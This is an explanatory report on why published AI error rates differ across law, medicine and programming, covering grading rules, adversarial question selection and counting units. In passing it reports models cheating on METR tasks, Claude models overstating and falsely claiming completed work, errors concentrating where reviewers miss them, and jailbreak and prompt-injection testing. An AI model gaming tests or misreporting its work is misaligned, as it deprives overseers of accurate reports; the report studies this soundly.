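# How Differences in Grading Distort Comparisons of AI Error Rates Across Domains

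## What an error rate counts and why domains are compared

Large language models are programs that write text in response to a request, and people now use them for legal research, medical notes, mathematics and programming. To measure how often they are wrong, researchers ask a model questions, grade the answers and publish the share that fail, called the error rate. Error rates differ widely between fields of use, or domains. A law firm or a hospital compares them to learn where a model is safe to use. Other readers want to know why the rates differ. One popular explanation is that models do worse in law than in mathematics because the people who rated their answers during training could not check legal answers properly. The published rates can support that explanation only if they measure roughly the same thing in both domains.

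An error rate is the number of errors counted divided by the number of chances to err. Suppose a model writes 20 answers containing 200 factual statements, and 10 of those statements, spread over 8 answers, are false. The error rate is 5% if we count false statements and 40% if we count answers with at least one false statement, and both figures are correct.

The full set of choices that turns answers into an error rate is the grading protocol. It has five parts:

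1. Questions. An evaluator can sample what users ordinarily ask, borrow an exam, or write questions because models tend to fail them.
2. Unit counted. One error might be a false statement, a whole answer with anything wrong in it, an invented citation, or a program that fails a test.
3. Marking rule. Exact match passes an answer only if its final text or number equals a stored answer, after simple clean-up. A rubric, which is a written list of criteria, often weighted, allows partial credit.
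4. Grader. A program, a qualified person or another language model applies the rule, and each makes mistakes of its own.
5. Denominator. The count of errors might be divided by all the questions, by the questions the model attempted, or by the statements or citations it produced.

Changing only the marking rule can greatly change a result. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of task, in hours of human work, that a model completes half the time. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate was 11.3 hours when METR counted attempts it classed as cheating as failures, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes, according to eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026). The higher figure is beyond the range where METR trusts its test. Although these estimates are task lengths rather than error rates, both measures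 are calculated from the same kind of pass-or-fail marks.

The conditions under which a model runs also affect its score. Nathan Lambert, in *Lecture 12* (2026), part of a course on training language models, treats a score as a property of a whole system, which includes the model, the prompt, the surrounding software, the hardware and the grader. He reports that longer time limits on one test of command-line work raised GPT-5.2's score by 6 to 15 points. A fair comparison has to hold these conditions equal, as well as the five parts of the protocol.

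Public comparisons often skip all of this. *A single factuality score is a single point of failure*, a blog post by the outsourcing company Firstsource, argues for separate tests in each industry and lists figures of 1.47% for clinical summaries, 17–33% for legal research and 19.7% for recommended software packages. It describes the first two as what one model can do in two settings, although the legal figure came from commercial research tools and the clinical figure from a separate study. *Why AI Is Still Confidently Wrong* (2026), by the consulting firm AlixPartners, similarly cites both a 3–14% error range from one test of answers drawn from supplied documents and a study in which 69% of ChatGPT's proposed references were invented. Firstsource draws a lesson about buying software, and AlixPartners draws one about corporate governance. Neither piece blames weak raters, but the claim about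 raters is based on lists like these.

### How models learn from raters and from automatic checks

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers train a model in stages. In pre-training, the model learns patterns from a very large body of text. In post-training, developers refine it, partly through reinforcement learning. The model produces answers, a signal rewards the good ones, and training makes similar answers more likely. The source of that signal matters here.

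It can come from people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, then learns to predict their picks by giving each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey of the method, give the usual assumption about how scores relate to choices:

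$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}$$

When two answers have equal scores, the rater is equally likely to pick either one, and when one answer leads by 2 points, the rater picks it about 88% of the time. Developers then adjust the language model toward answers with high scores, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The scores are only estimates of what raters preferred, so if raters preferred a false answer because it looked right, nothing in the formula corrects the mistake.

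The signal can also come from a program. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the program compares the model's numerical answer with a stored one, or runs the model's code against tests, and typically returns 1 or 0. Liu and colleagues note that this works especially well for mathematics and coding. They add that it applies only where the output can be verified objectively, and that even there it measures quality narrowly.

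Weak oversight means training feedback from raters who cannot reliably tell good answers from bad ones. Suppose a rater compares two legal memos, and one relies on a case that does not exist. She has to look the case up to catch the error. If she lacks the time or expertise, she may well prefer that memo for its fluency, and training on her choice then makes such memos more common. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that, in AI agents that do safety research, pressure to satisfy reviewers also leaves a model's mistakes concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. The same reasoning should apply to legal memos. An evaluator who has the same blind spots as the raters will miss these mistakes too and publish an error rate that is too low.

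### From domain differences to weak oversight

This report examines the inference that, because models make more errors in law than in mathematics and raters can check mathematics more easily, weak oversight causes the additional legal errors.

People who work closely with these systems hold versions of this view. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, April 2026), Ryan Greenblatt reports that Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 often oversold their work, glossed over problems and claimed to have finished when they had not. He saw this mostly on tasks that were large or difficult, outside ordinary software engineering, or hard for a program to check. He expects the main cause to be how developers grade hard-to-check tasks during reinforcement learning. But he compares kinds of task rather than domains, and he reports impressions rather than measured rates, mostly from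 his own use, which he warns is untypical. The tasks he describes are large and difficult as well as hard to check, so any of those features could produce the pattern.

The clearest general statement of a link between checking and progress is Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* (2025). Wei, an AI researcher, starts from the observation that checking and solving can take very different amounts of work. A sudoku takes a while to solve and moments to check. With an essay it can go the other way, since verifying every claim may take longer than writing the thing. His "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI on a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is", and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He lists five properties that make a task verifiable:

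- everyone agrees what a good solution is;
- a check takes seconds;
- many checks can run at once;
- the verdict tracks real quality closely;
- solutions can be ranked by degree, instead of merely passing or failing.

From this he predicts a "jagged edge", with AI much stronger on verifiable tasks than on the rest.

Verifier's law supports only part of the weak-oversight inference, because only some of its five properties concern raters being wrong, namely agreement on what is good and a verdict that tracks quality. Speed and scale concern how much practice a model gets. Wei's own explanation relies on these two, arguing that a network learns most when it can take many training steps, each carrying a lot of signal. A panel of lawyers who never misjudged a memo would still be far too slow to supply as many verdicts as a unit test. Models could therefore lag in law because law is hard to check,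 even if no rater had approved a bad answer.

Wei's evidence is that most benchmarks (standard test sets) are easy to verify and that AI has so far solved most of them. He adds that virtually all popular benchmarks of the past ten years have the first four properties, and that a benchmark without them would struggle to become popular. This somewhat weakens his argument, because if hard-to-check benchmarks hardly exist, there is almost nothing to compare the solved ones with. Progress on hard-to-check tasks may have been slow, but a list of popular benchmarks is poor evidence of it. Lambert makes a related point, that popular benchmarks reflect the best training practice of their time, and he sees developers moving toward using the same code both to train a model and to test it.

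### Checkability as a common cause

How checkable a domain is affects training and marking at the same time. This is the central difficulty in comparing domains.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) argues that models should be expected to do better on tasks that a program can score, because training by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards relies on automatic scoring. It also shows that one agent's results within a single domain can change with the grading method. The agent passed the human-written tests on 38% of a set of programming tasks, but none of the solutions that METR reviewed by hand was fit to merge into the project without changes.

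Across domains the marking changes almost as a matter of course. Giannone, Eyceoz and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability*, sort domains by the kind of check available: symbolic comparison for mathematics, running the program for coding, and a judgement about meaning for healthcare. They credit cheap, exact checks with making large-scale reinforcement learning possible in mathematics and coding. Evaluators use the same sorts of check when they compute a score. (Even these are less solid than they sound, since the programs that pick an answer out of a model's text are brittle.)

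Law has few such checks. *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (2024) found that some legal tasks are much easier to evaluate than others, partly because their correct answers are easier to identify. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) reports that automatic scoring of open-ended legal work is still an active research problem, because word-overlap measures favour shared phrasing and semantic-similarity measures capture a text's topic rather than its legal argument. Evaluators of such work therefore tend to rely on experts, rubrics or a model grader, which count different things from a program that compares two numbers.

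One cause thus has two effects, and a published rate mixes them. Let $P$ be the published rate in a domain, $E$ the rate that a single common protocol would give there, and $D = P - E$ the part that comes from the domain's own way of marking. Then

$$P_{\text{law}} - P_{\text{maths}} = (E_{\text{law}} - E_{\text{maths}}) + (D_{\text{law}} - D_{\text{maths}})$$

The claim about weak oversight concerns the first bracket. Published figures give only the sum.

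As an invented example, suppose that a common protocol fails any answer containing a false statement, and that models fail 10% of the time under it in both mathematics and law. The mathematics evaluators use exact match on the final number, so they pass the 3% of answers that reach the right number through a false step, and they publish an error rate of 7%. The legal evaluators also fail misgrounded answers, in which the statement is correct but the cited source does not support it. Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial*, a summary of the study behind the 17–33% figure, counts these as hallucinations. If another 8% of the legal answers are misgrounded, the legal evaluators publish 18%. The published rates differ by 11 points, even though the models made false statements equally often in both domains.

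Differences in grading can also make a real difference between domains look smaller than it is. For example, if legal experts overlook well-disguised errors, the published legal error rate will be too low. Showing that two protocols differ removes one piece of evidence for the inference about oversight, but does not refute it.

Adding more domains does not help much if marking also changes steadily as answers get harder to check. Even if error rates rose steadily across ten domains ordered by checkability, the trend could reflect training, marking, or both, just as a difference between two domains could. Better evidence comes from comparisons in which training and marking don't vary together, such as two domains marked in the same way, or models that received different oversight and then took the same test. Differences in checkability within a domain are also useful. Wei points out that an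 answer key makes a hard competition problem trivial to check, and in law it is easy to check whether a cited case exists.

Even if every domain were graded the same way, error rates could differ for other reasons. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) found that models invented 26.6% of references in language-processing and AI research and 50.1% in structural engineering, and attributes this ordering to how much of each field's literature is in the training data. References are about equally easy to look up in both fields, so difficulty in checking them is not an obvious explanation for the gap.

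## Check how the questions were chosen

Two error rates from the same domain can differ as much as rates from different domains. In Firstsource's list, clinical summaries had an error rate of 1.47%. *MHB* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a rate of 29.1% for the best model tested on medical questions that all contained a planted trap. That 20-fold difference is about as large as the one between medicine and law in Firstsource's list. The two medical studies also set different tasks and counted errors differently, so the traps may not account for the whole difference. But a reader comparing two rates should first find out where the questions came from, and there are four main sources.

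Some studies sample the requests that people actually send, known as naturally occurring prompts. Only this kind of sample can estimate how often users run into errors. But errors may be too rare to study without a very large sample, and nobody has prepared correct answers to the questions.

Exams have agreed answers and scores from human candidates, so they suit comparisons between models and people. But what examiners choose to test may have little to do with what users ask. Lu and colleagues note that MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams, mainly tests whether a model can recall facts rather than how it handles misleading or ambiguous information. A published exam may also be in a model's training data, which would make its error rate too low.

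An evaluator can also write questions as traps, for example by asking for the right dose of a drug that does not exist. Traps are good for finding out whether a model has a particular weakness, such as accepting a false premise. (The legal study behind the 17–33% figure included some false-premise questions.)

Finally, an evaluator can run an existing model, the reference model, on a large pool of questions and keep the ones it gets wrong. This takes little effort and produces a set of difficult questions, which also shows whether newer models still make the same mistakes. Both these questions and trap questions are adversarially chosen prompts, meaning they are in the test because models tend to fail them.

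### How filtering on one model's failures changes another model's rate

Imagine that models A and B answer the same 1,000 questions. Each gets 100 wrong, and they have 60 of these failures in common, so both have an error rate of 10%. An evaluator then makes a harder test by keeping only the 100 questions that A got wrong. B gets 60 of them wrong, and its published error rate is now 60%, although B has not changed at all. In general,

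$$P(B \text{ errs} \mid A \text{ errs}) = \frac{P(A \text{ and } B \text{ both err})}{P(A \text{ errs})} = \frac{0.06}{0.10} = 0.60$$

The filter has this effect only because A and B tend to fail on the same questions. If their failures were unrelated, B's error rate on those 100 questions would stay at about 10%. If they failed on exactly the same questions, it would be 100%. The size of the effect therefore depends on how many failures the models share. Models from one developer, with similar training data, probably share many.

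Two models can also answer about the same share of questions correctly and still err at very different rates. SimpleQA is a set of short factual questions that OpenAI released in 2024. OpenAI included most of them only if GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 had given a false answer. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two later models on this set. OpenAI o4-mini answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% wrongly. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly but only 26% wrongly, because it declined to answer the other 52%. A filter based on the errors of models that guess selects questions on which guesses are often wrong, and a model that declines to answer when it is unsure avoids much of the effect.

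Filtering questions can make a model's error rates differ between domains even when they are equal on the full set. Suppose models A and B each fail 10% of questions in both law and mathematics. B also fails 60 of the 100 law questions that A fails, but only 30 of the 100 mathematics questions that A fails. If the filter keeps only the questions A failed, B's error rate is 60% in law and 30% in mathematics.

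Filtering can also hide a real difference. Suppose both models fail 10% of legal questions and 2% of mathematical ones, and B fails 60% of the questions that A fails in each domain. B's error rate on the filtered questions is then 60% in both domains, even though its overall error rate is five times higher in law.

An evaluator who kept the right records could undo the filter. B's overall rate combines its rate on the questions A failed with its rate on the questions A got right:

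$$P(B \text{ errs}) = P(A \text{ errs})\,P(B \text{ errs} \mid A \text{ errs}) + P(A \text{ right})\,P(B \text{ errs} \mid A \text{ right})$$

In the first example, B fails 40 of the 900 questions that A got right, or 4.4%. The formula gives 0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.044, which is again 10%. To use the formula, the evaluator has to publish the share of the original pool that A failed and test B on a sample of the questions the filter removed.

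OpenAI has used a cruder correction. Its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), a document describing the tests run on the model, covers a test for harmful stereotypes in which the user has either a typically male or a typically female name. OpenAI picked more than 600 prompts on which an older model, GPT-4o-mini, often gave biased answers. It considers these prompts about ten times as difficult as ordinary ones, so it divides the result by 10. But no single divisor can be right for every model. In the invented example, the right divisor is 10 for A and 6 for B. Dividing B's 60% by 10 would give 6% instead of its true rate of 10%.

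Filtering also distorts the ranking of the models. A fails all of the filtered questions and B fails 60% of them, so B looks much better even though the two are equally accurate. Language models vary their answers from one run to the next, so some of A's failures will have been bad luck. If the evaluator ran A again on the same questions, it might seem to improve even though the model hadn't changed.

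OpenAI's recent tests of factual accuracy raise this problem because they use conversations in which users flagged a factual error by an earlier model. *GPT-5.5 The System Card*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, argues that this should give any new model a small advantage. It adds that GPT-5.5 makes many more claims than its predecessor, which makes each answer more likely to contain at least one false claim. The writer is unsure whether the result shows a general improvement.

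Flagged conversations also pass through a second filter, because a user has to notice the error. In law, users will probably miss the same well-disguised errors that weak raters miss, so a test made from their reports would contain few of those errors.

### Planted traps in medicine

Omar and colleagues, writing in *Communications Medicine* in 2025, planted false details in clinical prompts and concluded that language models are highly vulnerable to such attacks when they support clinical decisions. *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine* classes this study as unlike real-world use because the misrepresentation is intentional. But it counts a study by Shoval and colleagues as realistic, even though that study also used misleading prompts, to test whether models conform in psychiatric assessments. A misleading prompt can still resemble something a clinic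 might produce, since patients misremember drug names and doctors copy mistakes from old notes.

Lu and colleagues planted traps on a larger scale. They started with HealthBench, a set of 5,000 realistic conversations about health, and PMC-Patients, a collection of more than 160,000 patient summaries from published case reports. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro then rewrote the conversations, or wrote new questions about the summaries, so that each contained a trap. It also wrote a rubric of about four criteria for each case. A panel of 60 physicians checked that each trap was false but plausible and that the rubric matched it. The full test had 4,695 cases and 20,288 criteria.

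In one original conversation, a user reports severe chest pains and sweating, and the assistant tells them to call the emergency services. In the rewritten version, the assistant blames stress and recommends rest, and the user asks how best to rest. The model under test continues from there, so it has to contradict advice that appears to be its own. Another question asks for the "CRHI" of a patient's tumour, but Gemini invented that index.

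A second model, DeepSeek-R1, marked the answers. The published hallucination rate is the share of criteria that a model's answers failed:

| Model | Conversations | Patient summaries | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 16.5% | 34.6% | 29.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35.7% | 32.3% | 33.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.4% | 36.0% | 38.8% |
| Qwen3 | 51.3% | 62.4% | 59.0% |

Claude's rate doubles from the conversations to the patient summaries, while Gemini's falls slightly. The kind of trap affects both the rates and the ranking, even when the domain and grader stay the same. All these models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

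The main weakness is that Lu and colleagues did not report results for the same material without traps. Some of the failures might have occurred anyway, and there is no way to tell how many. The original HealthBench conversations would have made a natural comparison. Two of the tested models also helped run the study: Gemini wrote the traps, and DeepSeek marked all the answers, including its own. Gemini did best on the patient summaries, perhaps because it could recognise traps it had written, though it may simply be good at reading clinical text.

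The hallucination rate also includes some omissions. Lu and colleagues define a hallucination as plausible but incorrect or fabricated information, but one criterion in the tumour example requires the answer to discuss the patient's kidney function. An answer that leaves this out fails the criterion and adds to the hallucination rate, even if everything in it is true.

Lu and colleagues conclude from their results that models are too unreliable to work without supervision in high-stakes medicine. The models often went along with false information, which supports having a doctor check their answers. But the results do not show how often a hospital would see such failures, because that also depends on how often real questions contain these traps. Suppose a model fails 30% of questions containing a trap. If 1 in 100 real questions contains one, traps would cause failures in 0.3% of all questions.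 If 1 in 5 does, they would cause failures in 6%. Neither figure is comparable with the error rate on a legal test that has no traps or has traps of a different kind.

### The same model on different questions

Holding the model fixed shows the effect of the questions more directly. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports results on several sets of questions for gpt-5-thinking, the version of GPT-5 that reasons before it answers. One set consists of prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. On these prompts, 4.5% of the model's factual claims were wrong and 4.8% of its answers contained at least one major error, according to the card's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*.

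OpenAI also used two public benchmarks. LongFact uses questions written by a language model to ask for detailed answers about particular people, places or broad concepts. FActScore asks for biographies of notable people. According to OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*, about 1% or fewer of the model's claims were wrong on these two benchmarks. On SimpleQA, it got 40% of the questions wrong.

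| Questions | Web access | What the rate counts | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like real ChatGPT conversations | Yes | False claims | 4.5% |
| LongFact and FActScore | Yes | False claims | About 1% or less |
| SimpleQA | No | Wrong answers to short questions | 40% |

The increase from 4.5% to 40% doesn't isolate the effect of OpenAI's decision to keep questions that earlier models had failed, because other conditions also changed. On SimpleQA the model could not search the web, and each question had one short answer, whereas an ordinary reply contains several claims, many of them easy.

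The LongFact and FActScore result is easier to interpret because the model could search the web and OpenAI again counted false claims, although the grading procedures still differed somewhat. The error rate was lower on the artificial questions than on the realistic ones. A likely reason is that notable people and broad concepts are well documented online, while real users ask about all sorts of things. So questions written for a test are not necessarily harder than ordinary ones.

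The GPT-5.5 Instant card, from May 2026, has a cleaner design. OpenAI used one model grader with web access on three sets of prompts, and measured the share of false claims and the share of answers with an error. The first set represents fact-heavy ChatGPT conversations, the second contains conversations that users flagged, and the third has difficult medical, legal and financial prompts. Since the grader and the units are the same, differences between the sets come mostly from the prompts. Even so, OpenAI warns that none of the sets shows how common errors are in ordinary use. The first leaves out conversations with few factual claims. The third mixes law with medicine and finance, so a combined rate cannot show which field has the highest error rate.

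OpenAI's newer system cards have less to compare, because their dedicated tests of factual accuracy use only conversations that users flagged. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI expects error rates on these conversations to be "much higher than the true error rates in production". It measures whether the model makes any error and whether it repeats the error that the user flagged. The second measure favours new models even more than the first, because the earlier model made every flagged error by definition.

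OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) offers a better comparison. It covers breaches of OpenAI's content policies rather than factual errors, but the same problem of selection arises. OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations, had a model write a new final reply to each, and used automatic labels to find replies that broke its policies. It sampled uniformly from the available conversations, after excluding users who had not allowed this use of their data and conversations that included images or other media. It estimated that 0.03% of GPT-5.5's replies and 0.02% of its successor GPT-5.6 Sol's would break the policy on mental health.

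OpenAI also had simulated users hold long conversations designed to draw out bad replies about mental health. It reports that 18% of GPT-5.5's replies in these conversations broke policy, compared with 0.9% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. The adversarial rate was about 600 times the ordinary rate for GPT-5.5 and about 45 times for GPT-5.6 Sol. These ratios are rough, because the low rates are rounded and the two tests may have used different definitions. But they differ so much that no single conversion from adversarial to ordinary rates could work for both models.

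### Why evaluators use hard questions anyway

Developers have a good statistical reason to use hard questions, because models now get nearly all the easy ones right. In 2025 OpenAI found its standard test for disallowed content no longer useful for this reason and introduced a harder one. Suppose that two models fail 1% and 2% of ordinary questions. On 1,000 questions they would make about 10 and 20 errors, and a gap that small could be chance. If they fail 20% and 40% of a harder set, only 100 questions would produce about 20 and 40 errors, a gap much less likely to be chance.

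This is a good reason to use hard questions to rank models on a single test, but it does not make error rates comparable across tests, because the evaluator chose how hard the questions are. On HealthBench, for example, GPT-6 Astra scores 58.3 out of 100 overall and 36.6 on the hard subset. Comparing the hard-subset score with a score on an ordinary mathematics test would greatly overstate the difference between medicine and mathematics.

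Even the ranking is reliable only if the evaluator did not use one of the ranked models to pick the questions. For example, OpenAI compared GPT-6 Astra with two of its predecessors on jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's refusals. OpenAI had used attacking models to write prompts that could defeat earlier GPT models, and it warns that the predecessors' lower scores are expected for that reason. An evaluator could reduce this bias by choosing questions on which several unrelated models fail, or by having people judge the difficulty.

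A test full of traps can also produce an error rate near zero if developers have already fixed the weakness it targets. In one of OpenAI's tests, the evaluator hides malicious instructions in material that the model receives from connected services. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.1 resisted 64.9% of these attacks, while GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted essentially all of them. Clumsy traps can fail too, because they make the model more cautious, which is why the physicians checking Lu and colleagues' questions looked for traps that were too obvious. Readers who know only that a test is adversarial can't tell whether its error rate is higher than the rate in ordinary use, let alone by how much.

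### What to look for in a methods section

Papers and system cards often mention selection only in passing. These signs are worth looking for:

- Words such as "challenging", "adversarial" or "hard subset". The word "representative" needs care too. OpenAI describes one of its test sets as "representative of challenging examples from production data", which means that it represents the difficult conversations and not all of them.
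- A link between the questions and a model's past failures. OpenAI built that same test set around "cases in which our existing models were not yet giving ideal responses". The reader should find out which models these were, and whether they or close relatives appear in the results.
- Complaints or flags from users as the source of the questions. These bring in only the errors that users noticed.
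- Missing counts. A reader needs to know how many questions the evaluators started with and how many they kept. Some reports omit even the final number. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, quotes two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, who complained that the GPT-6 Astra card did not include the number of test items in an internal hallucination benchmark.
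- No comparison group. For trap questions, this would be the same questions without the traps. For filtered questions, it would be a sample of the ones that the evaluators discarded.
- No sampling rule. Evaluators who sampled real use should be able to state how they drew the sample and what they left out, as OpenAI did for its simulated GPT-5.6 conversations. If they give no rule, the rate describes only the questions in the test.

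## Check what is counted as one error and what it is divided by

Once readers know where the questions came from, they should check what the evaluators counted as an error and what they divided it by. The clinical rate of 1.47% in Firstsource's list is a share of sentences. The legal rates of 17% to 33% next to it are shares of whole answers, and the 19.7% for software is a share of recommended packages. An answer with many sentences has more chances to go wrong than a single sentence, so these figures would differ even if the models were equally reliable.

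### Sentences, claims, items and answers

A rate per sentence is easy to compute, but some sentences make many more claims than others. Suppose a medical note reads "Takes 5 mg of amlodipine every morning for high blood pressure", and the dose should be 10 mg. The note's error rate per sentence is 100%. If the evaluator splits the sentence into four claims (the drug, the dose, the time and the reason), the error rate per claim is 25%. Claims are a fairer unit for dense writing, but the rate then depends on how finely the evaluator splits the text.

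An error rate per recommended item covers only one kind of item, such as references or software packages, and ignores the rest of the answer. A program that names only real packages can still fail to run. A rate per whole answer usually counts the answer as wrong if anything in it is false. This is close to what a user wants to know before relying on an answer, but it penalises long answers. Some benchmarks, such as HalluHard, use different units for different domains.

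### Converting a rate per sentence into a rate per answer

Suppose that every sentence has the same probability $p$ of containing an error, whatever happens in the other sentences. A single sentence is then sound with probability $1-p$, and all $n$ sentences of an answer are sound with probability $(1-p)^n$. The probability $P$ that the answer contains at least one error is

$$P = 1-(1-p)^n$$

At 1.47% per sentence, this gives about 17.5% for an answer of 13 sentences and 33% for one of 27. Those are the two ends of the legal range. The formula also works in reverse, turning a rate per answer into a rate per sentence:

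$$p = 1-(1-P)^{1/n}$$

### Clinical notes and legal answers in the same unit

The clinical rate comes from *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, by Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025). They worked for Tortus AI, a company whose product writes clinical notes. In 18 experiments of 25 notes each, they tried different ways of turning transcripts of mock medical consultations into notes, nearly always with GPT-4. Two doctors compared every sentence of each note with the transcript, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. Of the 12,999 sentences in the 450 notes, 191 contained something the transcript did not support.

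The notes average about 28.9 sentences each. With $p = 0.0147$ and $n = 28.9$, the formula gives 35%, so about one note in three would contain at least one hallucination if the errors were independent.

The legal rates come from *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, 2025), which tested commercial research tools and counted a whole answer as wrong if it contained a single false statement. Lexis+ AI hallucinated on 17% of the questions and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on 33%. When errors are counted per document, the clinical notes do slightly worse than the worst legal tool.

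The reverse conversion, to a rate per sentence, requires the length of the legal answers. Magesh gives averages of 350 words for Westlaw and 219 for Lexis+ AI, and notes that Westlaw's longer answers are more likely to contain at least one hallucination. At an assumed 20 words per sentence, the answers have about 17.5 and 11 sentences. The rates per sentence are roughly 2.3% for Westlaw and 1.7% for Lexis+ AI, or 3.3% and 2.1% excluding questions the tools did not fully answer. Westlaw's published rate is 22 times the clinical rate, but its rate per sentence is only about twice the clinical rate.

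### Why clustered errors lower the result

The formula assumes that errors are independent, and they seldom are. Take the earlier example of 20 answers in which 10 of the 200 statements are false, and suppose that each answer has 10 statements. The formula predicts the same 40% as before, or 8 answers with an error. But if all 10 false statements are in the same answer, the share is only 5%. If they are in 10 different answers, it is 50%. The share depends on how many errors an affected answer contains:

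$$\text{share of answers with an error} = \frac{\text{errors per answer}}{\text{errors per affected answer}}$$

The 450 clinical notes contained 191 hallucinations, or 0.42 per note. Asgari and colleagues do not report the average number of hallucinations per affected note. If each affected note contained just one, 42% of the notes would be affected. If affected notes contained two on average, the share would be 21%.

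Errors in a clinical note are likely to cluster, since a confusing consultation can cause several mistakes and an invented diagnosis can lead to an invented treatment. The number of errors also depended on how the model wrote the note. In one of the 18 experiments, GPT-4 first broke the transcript into separate facts and then wrote the note from them. Those 25 notes contained 54 hallucinations, more than a quarter of the total. The other 137 hallucinations could have affected at most 137 notes, so at most 162 of the 450 notes, or 36%, contained one. Applying the formula separately to this experiment and to the other 17 gives about 31% instead of 35%, assuming notes of equal length. Any clustering within the experiments would lower the figure further. Differences in note length would also lower it, because each extra sentence adds less to the chance of at least one error.

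### Software packages

Programmers install packages of ready-made code from public registries. When a model recommends a package that does not exist, an attacker can publish malicious code under that name.

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, measured how often models recommend software packages that do not exist. They had 16 models write Python code, and 14 of those also write JavaScript. They then asked each model which packages the work required and checked the names against lists from the two languages' registries. Of the 2.23 million packages recommended, 440,445 (19.7%) did not exist.

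The models produced 576,000 code samples, which works out to about 3.9 recommended packages per sample. The formula then predicts that 57% of samples contain an invented package, but it assumes that errors are independent, which is a poor assumption here. Spracklen and colleagues asked for packages twice per sample, once from the code and once from the original question, so the same invented name could count twice. They also reran 500 prompts that had produced an invented package, ten times each, and in 43% of cases the same invented name came back every time. Some prompts evidently cause errors reliably, while many others may cause none.

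The 19.7% figure also combines commercial models, which invented 5.2% of their packages, with open-source models, which invented 21.7%. Since the clinical study used GPT-4 and Westlaw's tool appears to rely on it, GPT-4's rate of 4.05% for Python packages is a better comparison.

| Study and system | Published rate | Units per answer | Estimated share of answers with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asgari and colleagues, clinical notes | 1.47% of sentences | 28.9 | 35% |
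| Magesh, Lexis+ AI | 17% of answers | – | 17% |
| Magesh, Westlaw | 33% of answers | – | 33% |
| Spracklen and colleagues, all models | 19.7% of packages | 3.9 | 57% |
| Spracklen and colleagues, GPT-4 in Python | 4.05% of packages | 3.8 | 15% |

Medicine has by far the lowest published rate, but after conversion, the clinical notes have a higher rate than both legal tools and more than twice the rate of GPT-4's Python code. The estimates for notes and code are probably too high because of clustering.

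The unit matters even when comparing two models on the same task. In Python, DeepSeek 33B and MagiCoder 7B invented almost the same share of the packages they recommended, 16.5% and 16.6%. But MagiCoder recommended 6.4 packages per code sample and DeepSeek 2.2, so MagiCoder averaged 1.06 invented packages per sample and DeepSeek 0.37.

Data from a later study can be used to test the formula. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) ran the same prompts on five newer models and reported errors per package and per response. The models invented 3.6% to 5.0% of the packages they mentioned, and 2.2% to 3.4% of their responses contained an invented package. Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned about 0.86 packages per response and invented 4.09% of them. The formula predicts that 3.5% of its responses contain an invented package, but the actual share was 2.75%. Across the five models, the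 actual share was 14% to 22% below the prediction. This difference is modest, but errors have more room to cluster in long documents than in these short lists of packages.

Churilov concludes that the newer models invent packages at about the same rate as the commercial models of 2024. This is true per package but not per code sample. GPT-4 Turbo invented about 0.13 packages per code sample in the earlier study, and Claude Haiku 4.5 invented 0.03 in the later one. Much of this drop probably comes from a difference in method, because Churilov took package names from the responses instead of asking the models for lists.

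Even a rate per package can be calculated in two ways. An evaluator can pool all the packages and divide once, or work out a rate for each prompt and average those rates. Suppose one response recommends ten packages, eight of them invented, and another recommends two real ones. The pooled rate is 8/12, or 67%, while the average of 80% and 0% is 40%. Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026) report both rates for eight small open models in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*. For Qwen-1.5b writing Rust, the pooled rate was 63.1% and the average 39.8%, because long lists contained a larger share of invented names. Djire and colleagues also count a prompt with no recommended packages as 0%, which lowers the average for a model that often recommends nothing.

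### What still differs after conversion

The three tasks still differ after the units are converted. GPT-4 was given the whole consultation and only had to report it faithfully in a clinical note. The legal tools had to find the right documents and then interpret them. The models in the software study recommended packages from memory.

Access to sources makes a large difference to hallucination rates within law. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) puts the rate at 43% for GPT-4, which had no legal database to search, and 17% for Lexis+ AI. A higher rate in law than in medicine could therefore reflect the work of finding sources, even if models were trained equally well in both fields.

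The definition of an error also differs between the studies. In the clinical study, an error is anything in the note that the transcript doesn't support. If the doctor misstates a dose and the note repeats it, the note still counts as correct. A true detail in the note counts as a hallucination if nobody mentioned it. The legal study checked answers against the law itself. The package study checked only whether a package with that name existed, so a real but useless package was not counted as an error.

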